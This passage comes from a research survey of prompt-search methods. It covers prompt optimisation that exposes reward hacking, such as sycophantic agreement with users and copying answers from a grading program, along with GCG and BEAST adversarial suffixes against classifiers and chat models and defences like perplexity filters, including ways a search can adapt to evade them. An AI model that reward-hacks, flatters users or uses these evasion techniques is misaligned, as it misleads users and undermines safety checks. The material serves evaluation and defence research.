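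The researchers also had a language model delete the instructions that described an exploit. This generally reduced hacking and lowered the flawed reward, but raised a second reward that measured what they wanted. In a shortened Targeted Sycophancy prompt, the language model deleted the rule for sorting users and the instruction to agree with trusting ones. The remaining instructions were to cite psychology and recommend professional help.

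This is good evidence that the deleted instructions caused at least part of the hacking. But some edited prompts still caused a little hacking through phrases that did not describe the exploit. In Hinted MMLU, some hints looked like a grading program, and calling the model a "logic engine" that works with a grading script made it copy the answer from the program more often. In Targeted Sycophancy, telling the model to use words such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance" tended to make it support users' beliefs with pseudoscience.

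A prompt may also leave out an exploit that the model already uses. In an early version of Word Chain, the model often wrote no criticism of its own work even before the search began, so GEPA did not need to add an instruction to hide flaws. Biddulph and Carroll had to ask for criticism more forcefully before the search could reveal the incentive. A prompt with no suspicious instructions is therefore only weak evidence that a reward is sound.

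In two of the three environments, no prompt earned as much reward as the model trained by reinforcement learning. Showing GEPA some of the trained model's replies narrowed the gap, even without the reasoning behind them. Some of what the trained model learned may be hard to put into words, or GEPA may have failed to find a prompt that describes it.

### Rival prompts

Running a prompt can show that it produces a behaviour. The prompt explains the behaviour only if it also correctly describes the cause, and the rule it states should predict what happens in new cases.

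Two prompts can give conflicting rules and get the same score. Suppose every training example lists words from shortest to longest, such as "cat, horse, elephant", and the correct answer is always the final word, here "elephant". "Name the longest word" and "Name the last word" will both get every answer right. If a search returns only one of these prompts, its rule will look like the explanation, but a list such as "elephant, horse, cat" would distinguish the two rules.

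Rival prompts are even harder to separate when scores are noisy. If a prompt's true accuracy is 50%, its measured accuracy on 300 test questions has a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points, so a lead of two or three points may well be luck. In *When Does GEPA Merge Help?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated GEPA searches with up to three random seeds, and the final accuracy had a standard deviation of about 3 to 5 points on the noisier tasks.

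They also found three cases in which a version of GEPA that merges prompts did at least 20 points worse than GEPA without merging. When they repeated some of these runs with other seeds, the gap shrank to a few points. Anyone who had used the wording of a prompt from the first run to explain why merging failed would have been explaining a result that usually didn't happen.

An instruction that turns up in several independent runs is more likely to reflect something about the task. But if the same language model writes every prompt, it may also repeat advice it tends to give anyway. A researcher can test for this by running the search again with the rewards shuffled among the replies. If the instruction still appears about as often, its appearance is weak evidence of what the task rewards. Melcer and colleagues found that criticism based on wrong answers still produced prompts that worked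 about as well, which suggests that this could happen.

### The writing model's habits

Some of a prompt's content may reflect how language models write instructions. *ESPO* (2026) found that when GEPA started from a good prompt, it kept adding minor rules while accuracy stayed about the same. A reader might take each new rule as a sign of a problem in the task. *ESPO* introduces a competing method, however, so its account of GEPA's weaknesses may be biased.

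Long prompts can contain useful instructions. When Zhao, Yang and colleagues limited the writing model's output to 2,000 tokens, average accuracy on four tasks fell by 3.5 points. The limit may have cut off some of those instructions, but the drop is close to the variation between runs.

A rule can also come from a few memorable examples. One optimised prompt in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) forbids empty answers and warns the model about long paragraphs, such as "detailed railroad or geographic descriptions". The warning suggests that the model sometimes got stuck on these paragraphs and failed to answer. Counting empty answers with and without the instruction would show whether forbidding them works. The warning about railways needs a separate test, because the model that wrote the prompt may have seen only one or two such paragraphs.

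The model that rewrites a prompt can miss the main problem with it. *Reflection in the Dark* (2026) reports a test on school maths questions that started from a defective prompt. GEPA lowered accuracy from 23.81% to 13.50%, while VISTA, the paper's own method, raised it to 87.57%. VISTA has separate models write explicit guesses about what is wrong and tests the guesses on small batches of examples. The gap suggests that GEPA's rewrites, even if they sounded sensible, had not fixed the main fault.

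*RLPE* (2026) likewise says that prompt-optimisation tools are only as good as the language model behind them, and it trains a model specifically to write better prompts. Such a model should find more of the rules that matter, but it may not be any better at explaining why its prompts raise the score.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system in which a change to the prompt raised a judge model's acceptance rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no more precise at finding defects. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary.

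### Removing and rewording parts

Reading a prompt is a poor way to tell which parts improve the score. Zhao, Yang and colleagues tried to predict whether GEPA would accept a merged prompt, using 16 measures of the text such as its overlap with earlier prompts and a language model's rating of its clarity. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best prediction reached 0.58. Predictions based on the prompts' results on a sample of questions reached 0.987, but GEPA decides using those same results, so a high figure was almost guaranteed. A careful human reader might do better than the 16 measures, but the study gives little reason to rely on one.

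In *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, Gong and Wen (2026) examined which prompt edits were associated with better scores. Their main analysis covered 2,095 edits by one prompt optimiser, with GPT-4o rating features such as clarity and irrelevant detail. Of the 60 combinations of feature and task type they tested, only two remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Both were on tasks that require following a sequence of steps. Edits that added irrelevant detail were associated with a 6-point loss in accuracy compared with other edits, and edits that told the model to monitor its own reasoning were associated with a gain of about 6 points.

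The same feature may have a different effect on other tasks. Irrelevant detail was associated with a 3-point gain on commonsense questions, though that result was not significant after the correction. An optimiser also tends to change several things at once, so Gong and Wen describe these patterns as associations rather than effects of the edits.

To find the effect of one instruction, a researcher has to change it while keeping the rest of the prompt the same. PMPO's masking does this during the search by removing one part at a time. Researchers can also run this test, and several others, on a finished prompt. For example, a search might find the prompt "You are a curious tutor. Keep answers short. End every reply with a question." The table gives invented results for it.

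| Prompt | Replies that end with a question |
|---|---|
| No prompt | 10% |
| Full prompt | 90% |
| Without the last sentence | 40% |
| The last sentence alone | 85% |
| Last sentence reworded as "Finish by asking the reader something" | 88% |
| Last sentence reversed to "Never end a reply with a question" | 5% |

The last sentence is a good explanation of most of the behaviour. It works almost as well alone, still works when reworded, and has the opposite effect when its meaning is reversed. But without it, 40% of replies still end with a question, probably because of the words "curious tutor". Some phrases in Biddulph and Carroll's edited prompts similarly kept some hacking going.

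If the reworded sentence had produced only 15%, the effect would have depended on particular words more than on their meaning. The full prompt would still have worked and looked just as convincing.

Even an instruction that passes all these tests explains only the prompted model's behavior. A model trained by reinforcement learning in the same environment may have learned a different rule that earns a similar reward. In Targeted Sycophancy, for example, it might respond to how confidently users write and ignore whether they consult professionals, if the two are correlated. To test this, a researcher could write messages from confident users who always consult a professional and from hesitant users who never do, then check whether the trained model treats them as the prompt predicts.

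## What a search can establish about robustness

A robust model keeps behaving correctly when someone changes its input to make it fail. If a search finds a prompt that makes the model fail, the model has a weakness. If the search finds no such prompt, one may still exist among those it could not propose or did not try before its budget ran out.

### What a failed search rules out

A random search that finds no working strings still limits the share of strings that could work. Suppose someone draws 1,280 ten-token strings uniformly at random from the vocabulary, adds each to the end of an input, and none of them makes the model fail. They can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.23% of all ten-token strings would work on that input, because at that rate there is only a 5% chance that none of the 1,280 would work. With a vocabulary of 50,000, however, 0.23% of the possible strings is still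 about 2 × 10⁴⁴. The limit applies only to ten-token strings, and it provides almost no evidence about readable ones, because random draws almost never produce them.

GCG is usually a harder test to pass, but a failed run doesn't give even this limit on the share of prompts that work, because each candidate depends on the ones before it. Only an exhaustive search can rule prompts out completely, as Bhargava and colleagues did for prompts of one token.

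### Two searches on the same classifiers

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* compared searches on classifiers of different sizes. The researchers trained Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion, on tasks such as recognising spam and telling positive film reviews from negative ones. Each search added tokens to the end of an input to turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The researchers ran random replacement on the Pythia models, with 1,280 attempts per input. GCG also had 1,280 attempts on three of the six tasks, in ten rounds of 128 candidates, but it had only two rounds on the other three.

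Larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it did better against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. When the task was to say which of two words was longer, size made no clear difference. The results for random replacement were similarly mixed.

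The budget had a much more regular effect. Success rates rose smoothly as the researchers gave each search more compute, so a rate that is low at one budget would probably be higher at a larger one.

The researchers then used adversarial training, which adds inputs found by a search to the training data with their correct labels. On several tasks, five rounds cut GCG's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Models trained against GCG also resisted BEAST, the beam search that takes its tokens from a language model. Training against random replacement helped much less. It lowered GCG's success rate from above 95% to below 75% on small models, and by less on larger ones.

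At any given model size, doubling the compute used for adversarial training increased the compute an attacker needed to reach a 2% success rate, but less than doubled it. This advantage for the attacker shrank as the models grew. The researchers suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues, but that is a long extrapolation from models of up to 12 billion parameters.

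*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, from July 2026, used both searches to test finished defences. GCG again ran for ten rounds of 128 candidates, and random replacement made up to 500 attempts. The table gives their success rates on 100 film reviews.

| Defence | Llama 3.1 8B, random | Llama 3.1 8B, GCG | Qwen2.5 3B, random | Qwen2.5 3B, GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
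| None | 93% | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| R2D2, which trains on texts found by GCG | 8% | 58% | 7% | 35% |
| CAT, which trains on altered token vectors | 1% | 8% | 3% | 35% |
| LAT, which trains on altered activity inside the model | 0% | 2% | 6% | 10% |
| The study's own cheaper version of LAT | 5% | 15% | 38% | 26% |

GCG usually found more failures than random replacement. For the Llama model with R2D2, a test using only random replacement would have measured a failure rate of 8%, even though GCG could make the model fail on 58% of reviews.

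The order is reversed for the study's own defence on Qwen, where random replacement succeeded more often than GCG with fewer candidates. The gap was 12 points on 100 reviews and might not reappear on a new set, but it shows that GCG missed working strings for at least 12% of these reviews. The researchers suggest that random strings exploited the model's tendency to call negative reviews positive, which GCG had not fully exposed.

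A weak test can also hide the difference between a good defence and a bad one. The study's method corrects the model's internal activity at the last few tokens of the input. On a Pythia model, GCG succeeded 61% of the time when the method corrected only the final token and 26% when it corrected the last 20. Random replacement had a low success rate in both cases, so testing with it alone would have given little reason to prefer correcting 20 tokens.

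Robustness also depends on the task. On the same Pythia model with LAT, GCG succeeded 14% of the time on film reviews but 88% of the time when the model had to check whether two passwords matched. The password inputs were only 12 to 20 tokens long, so ten extra tokens changed them far more. The study also leaves open how its defence would fare against larger search budgets or a search that knows which tokens the defence protects.

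### GCG on larger chat models

*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested GCG on three chat models, using requests that a model should refuse. It ran the search ten times per request and scored about 20,000 candidates in each run. GPT-4o judged 62.6% of runs successful on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, 39.9% on a Llama model with 1 billion, and 4.0% on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI.

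They attribute the fall to size, arguing that a larger model's loss is harder to optimise. But the three models also come from different companies and had different safety training, and GPT-OSS-20B writes out its reasoning before it replies, any of which could explain the result. If the loss is harder to optimise, the rate may be low partly because the search needed more steps, rather than because the model has fewer weaknesses.

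An average over ten runs also doesn't show how many requests the search succeeded on at least once. With an average success rate of 4%, that share could be anywhere from 4%, if the same requests succeeded in every run, to 40%, if every success was on a different request. Someone who needs only one working prompt per request can run the search ten times and keep any prompt that works, so the average may make the model look much more robust than it is.

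A successful search proves a weakness only if the test for success is sound. When Tan and colleagues counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, the success rate on the Qwen model rose from 62.6% to 93.3%. Many of the extra successes probably contained nothing harmful. Classifiers are easier to test because the correct label is known, provided that the added tokens don't change it.

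### Where the added tokens go

Most of these tests put the added tokens at the end of the input. In *Beyond Suffixes* (2026), Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan ran GCG on five chat models of about 7 billion parameters, once with the tokens before the request and once with them after it. Neither position was better overall. Putting the tokens first raised the success rate on a Qwen model from 45% to 60% but lowered it on a Mistral model from 94% to 71%.

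They then tried each finished string in both positions and counted a success if either one worked. This usually raised the success rate, by up to 16 points on the model the string came from and by up to 49 points on other models. Some of the rise may come from giving each string two chances, but a test at one fixed position still understates how often these strings can succeed.

Moving the attack tokens can also defeat a defence. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, adversarial training used attack tokens at the end of the input. Larger models kept most of the protection when the tokens were moved to 90% of the way through the text, but no model kept much of it when they were moved to the beginning. That last test used only one random seed.

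The July 2026 study found a different pattern on film reviews. Without a defence, GCG succeeded 97% of the time at the end of a review, 58% near the end and 26% at the beginning. The classifier's answer comes from the last token, so nearby tokens influence it most directly. With a version of the study's defence, the rates were 26%, 34% and 24%. The end was no longer the most vulnerable position, although these differences are small for a sample of 100 reviews.

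### Filters and random changes

A filter can block prompts to which a language model assigns low probability. For example, a limit of 8 on the average negative log-probability per token would block Cherepanova and Zou's typical garbled prompt (11.7) but allow their typical readable one (4.1). The filter doesn't change the model it protects, so if a fluent prompt can produce the same bad reply, it will still get through.

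Filters also have trouble with short strings in long texts. Ten garbled tokens after 200 ordinary ones would raise the average only from 4.1 to about 4.5. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* therefore measured perplexity in windows of ten tokens, using 21 inputs before and after BEAST added its tokens. The highest perplexity in any window rose for only two inputs, and the average rose for nine and fell for the other 12. Ordinary inputs varied so much that any fixed limit would have blocked many of them or missed many of the altered ones.

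Many harmful requests are plain sentences, so their perplexity gives no grounds for blocking them. *Prefix Probing* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested a perplexity filter on five collections of harmless and harmful requests. Its F1, which combines the share of harmful requests it caught with the share of its alarms that were correct, was between 23 and 37 out of 100, depending on which of eight models supplied the probabilities. On a collection that is half harmful, flagging every request would score 67. The filter's inventors designed it to catch optimised strings, so the result shows that most harmful requests fall outside its purpose, not that it fails at that purpose.

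Another kind of defence changes the prompt before the model reads it, for example by deleting random tokens or rewording the text. Fragile garbled prompts often fail after such changes. If a defence deletes each token with 10% probability, a 20-token prompt that needs every token will survive about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). A fluent request usually keeps its meaning without a "the" or a "please", and a paraphrase is meant to preserve meaning, including harmful meaning. Such a defence could therefore stop nearly every prompt from an ordinary GCG search but do little against a person who asks clearly.

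A fairer test lets the search take the defence into account. If the defence filters out less fluent prompts, the search can include fluency in its score. BEAST still succeeded on most requests to Vicuna when Sadasivan and colleagues blocked its less fluent prompts. If the defence changes prompts at random, the search can score each candidate on several altered copies. A defence that withstands such a search has passed a stronger test, but the result covers only the prompts that search could reach.

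### Searching for openings that reveal harmful requests

The same tools can help defenders. Yang and colleagues use likelihood to detect harmful requests before the model answers. Their "prefixes" are possible openings of the model's reply, which are called targets in prompt search. A model trained to refuse harmful requests should give a refusing opening a higher probability after a harmful request than after a harmless one.

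The method looks for the openings that show this difference most clearly:

1. Collect a few dozen harmless and harmful requests.
2. Start with an empty opening and extend it with tokens the model considers likely after those requests.
3. For each extended opening, compute the average log-probability per token after the harmless requests and subtract the average after the harmful ones.
4. Keep the openings with the largest differences in either direction, and repeat until they reach a maximum length.

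This is a beam search that uses only forward passes. Openings with a positive difference tend to be agreeable, and those with a negative difference tend to be refusals. When a new request arrives, the detector computes:

Harm score = average log-probability of the refusing openings − average log-probability of the agreeable openings

If the refusing openings average −0.8 after a request and the agreeable ones average −2.5, the request's score is 1.7. If the averages are −3.0 and −0.5, the score is −2.5. The detector flags any request that scores above a chosen threshold. Because the model has to process the request anyway, scoring the openings added only 3 to 15 milliseconds.

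Across the five collections, the detector had an average F1 of 79 to 86, depending on the model. With Qwen2.5-72B it scored 86.1, slightly above the 85.6 of the best separate safety classifiers that Yang and colleagues tested. Searching for openings helped most where handwritten ones worked badly. With Qwen3-8B and handwritten openings, the detector ranked a harmful request above a harmless one only 30% of the time, worse than guessing, but with searched openings it did so 84% of the time. For Qwen2.5-32B, the search made almost no difference.

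A typical GCG attack searches for a prompt that makes an agreeable opening more likely, which also lowers the detector's harm score. A prompt that succeeds against the model may therefore get past the detector without any extra effort. On the one collection that focuses on attempts to get around safety training, the detector scored 81 to 82 with the three models compared, while the best separate classifier scored 89.7.

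### Searching for openings that make agents refuse

In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) searched for openings that change the behavior of agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using websites or running code. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary web tasks, with no harmful examples, its success on such tasks rose from 2% to 22%, but the share of harmful web tasks it completed also rose, from 24% to 62%.

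Forcing every reply to begin with "I can't" made this agent refuse all the harmful web tasks but also halved its success on ordinary ones. Hahm and colleagues therefore searched for an opening that would make the agent refuse harmful tasks without hurting its performance on ordinary ones. In each of 20 rounds, a language model wrote five candidates, and the researchers scored each by adding the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks to its refusal rate on harmful ones. The best candidates served as examples for later rounds. The score depends only on the agent's behavior, so it requires no token probabilities.

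On average, the best openings raised refusals of harmful tasks by 68 percentage points for web agents and 45 points for coding agents, while success on ordinary tasks fell by 1.8 points. The search for web agents used only seven harmless and seven harmful tasks, so it is encouraging that the openings also worked on the 63 harmful tasks held back for testing. But the protection was far from complete, and the Llama coding agent still refused only 36% of harmful tasks.

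The position of the searched text also mattered. On the Llama web agent, a searched opening for the reply led to refusals on 79.4% of harmful tasks, compared with 14.3% for text that the same search found for the end of the user's message. The opening fixes the agent's first few words, which text in the user's message can only influence. Still, text at the end of the user's message raised refusals by 66 percentage points on a Gemini coding agent, where outsiders can't set the opening of a reply.

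Hahm et al. and Yang et al. tested their defences on fixed lists of requests. These tests estimate how the defences handle similar requests, but a search for requests that get past the defences could find weaknesses that the lists miss.

### What a successful prefix changes

After finding a weakness, a researcher may want to know what kind it is. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (Chen, 2026) studied this with soft prefixes, which are learned vectors placed in front of a prompt. The task was to judge short logical arguments, such as "All R are Q, all Q are P, therefore all R are P." A program can compute the correct answer for each argument exactly.

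Chen kept the models fixed and trained prefixes to make the models call valid arguments invalid, or contradictory sets of statements consistent. No extra premise could justify either change, because a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows from those premises plus others, and adding a statement can't remove a contradiction. A model that changes its answer in either of these ways has therefore made a mistake, even if it reads the prefix as new information.

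The prefixes also worked on arguments with logical forms that were not in their training data. With new wording or rephrased instructions, they reversed 72% to 90% of the targeted correct answers from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 53% to 72% from Qwen3-8B and 40% to 56% from Gemma 4 31B. In repeated tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma 4 31B, the prefixes beat random vectors of the same size in all 16 comparisons, by 37 to 99 percentage points. Each main test covered only six logical forms in four wordings, so the exact rates are uncertain.

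A prefix with a high rate of reversals might simply make the model prefer "invalid", whatever the argument, rather than interfere with its logical reasoning. Such a prefix would reverse the model's answer to every valid argument and leave its answers to invalid ones correct, so it would look both powerful and precise. To test this explanation, Chen measured each answer's margin, which is the model's score for the answer the prefix favours minus its score for the other answer. The model gives the favoured answer when the margin is above zero.

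The simplest explanation is that the prefix adds the same amount to every margin. The table uses invented numbers to show how this explanation could predict the answers correctly and still be wrong about the model.

| Argument | Margin without the prefix | Prediction if the prefix adds 4 | Margin with the prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| B | −3 | 1 | 7 |
| C | −6 | −2 | −0.2 |

The prediction is right that A and B will change and C won't, but wrong about how far each margin moves. Chen found much the same with both Qwen models. Simple formulas based on the original margin and the correct answer often predicted which answers would change, but generally not the final margins. On Gemma, the formulas also predicted the final margins more accurately.

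The prefixes mainly created a broad preference for one answer. When Chen changed which letter stood for that answer, the preference followed the answer's meaning, so it was not just a preference for a letter. The model did not seem to learn a general logical operation from the prefixes, since their effects did not carry over reliably between the two tasks.

The training objective may have encouraged this result. It rewarded the favoured answer on the targeted arguments and the correct answer on all arguments, and the favoured answer was also correct for the untargeted ones. A broad preference for that answer was therefore an easy way to score well. Training with a different objective might produce prefixes that affect only certain kinds of argument. Soft prefixes are also weaker evidence of what users can do than typed prompts would be. Chen tried short, irrelevant phrases, which changed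 some individual answers. Unlike the effects of the learned vectors, these changes did not carry over to new arguments.
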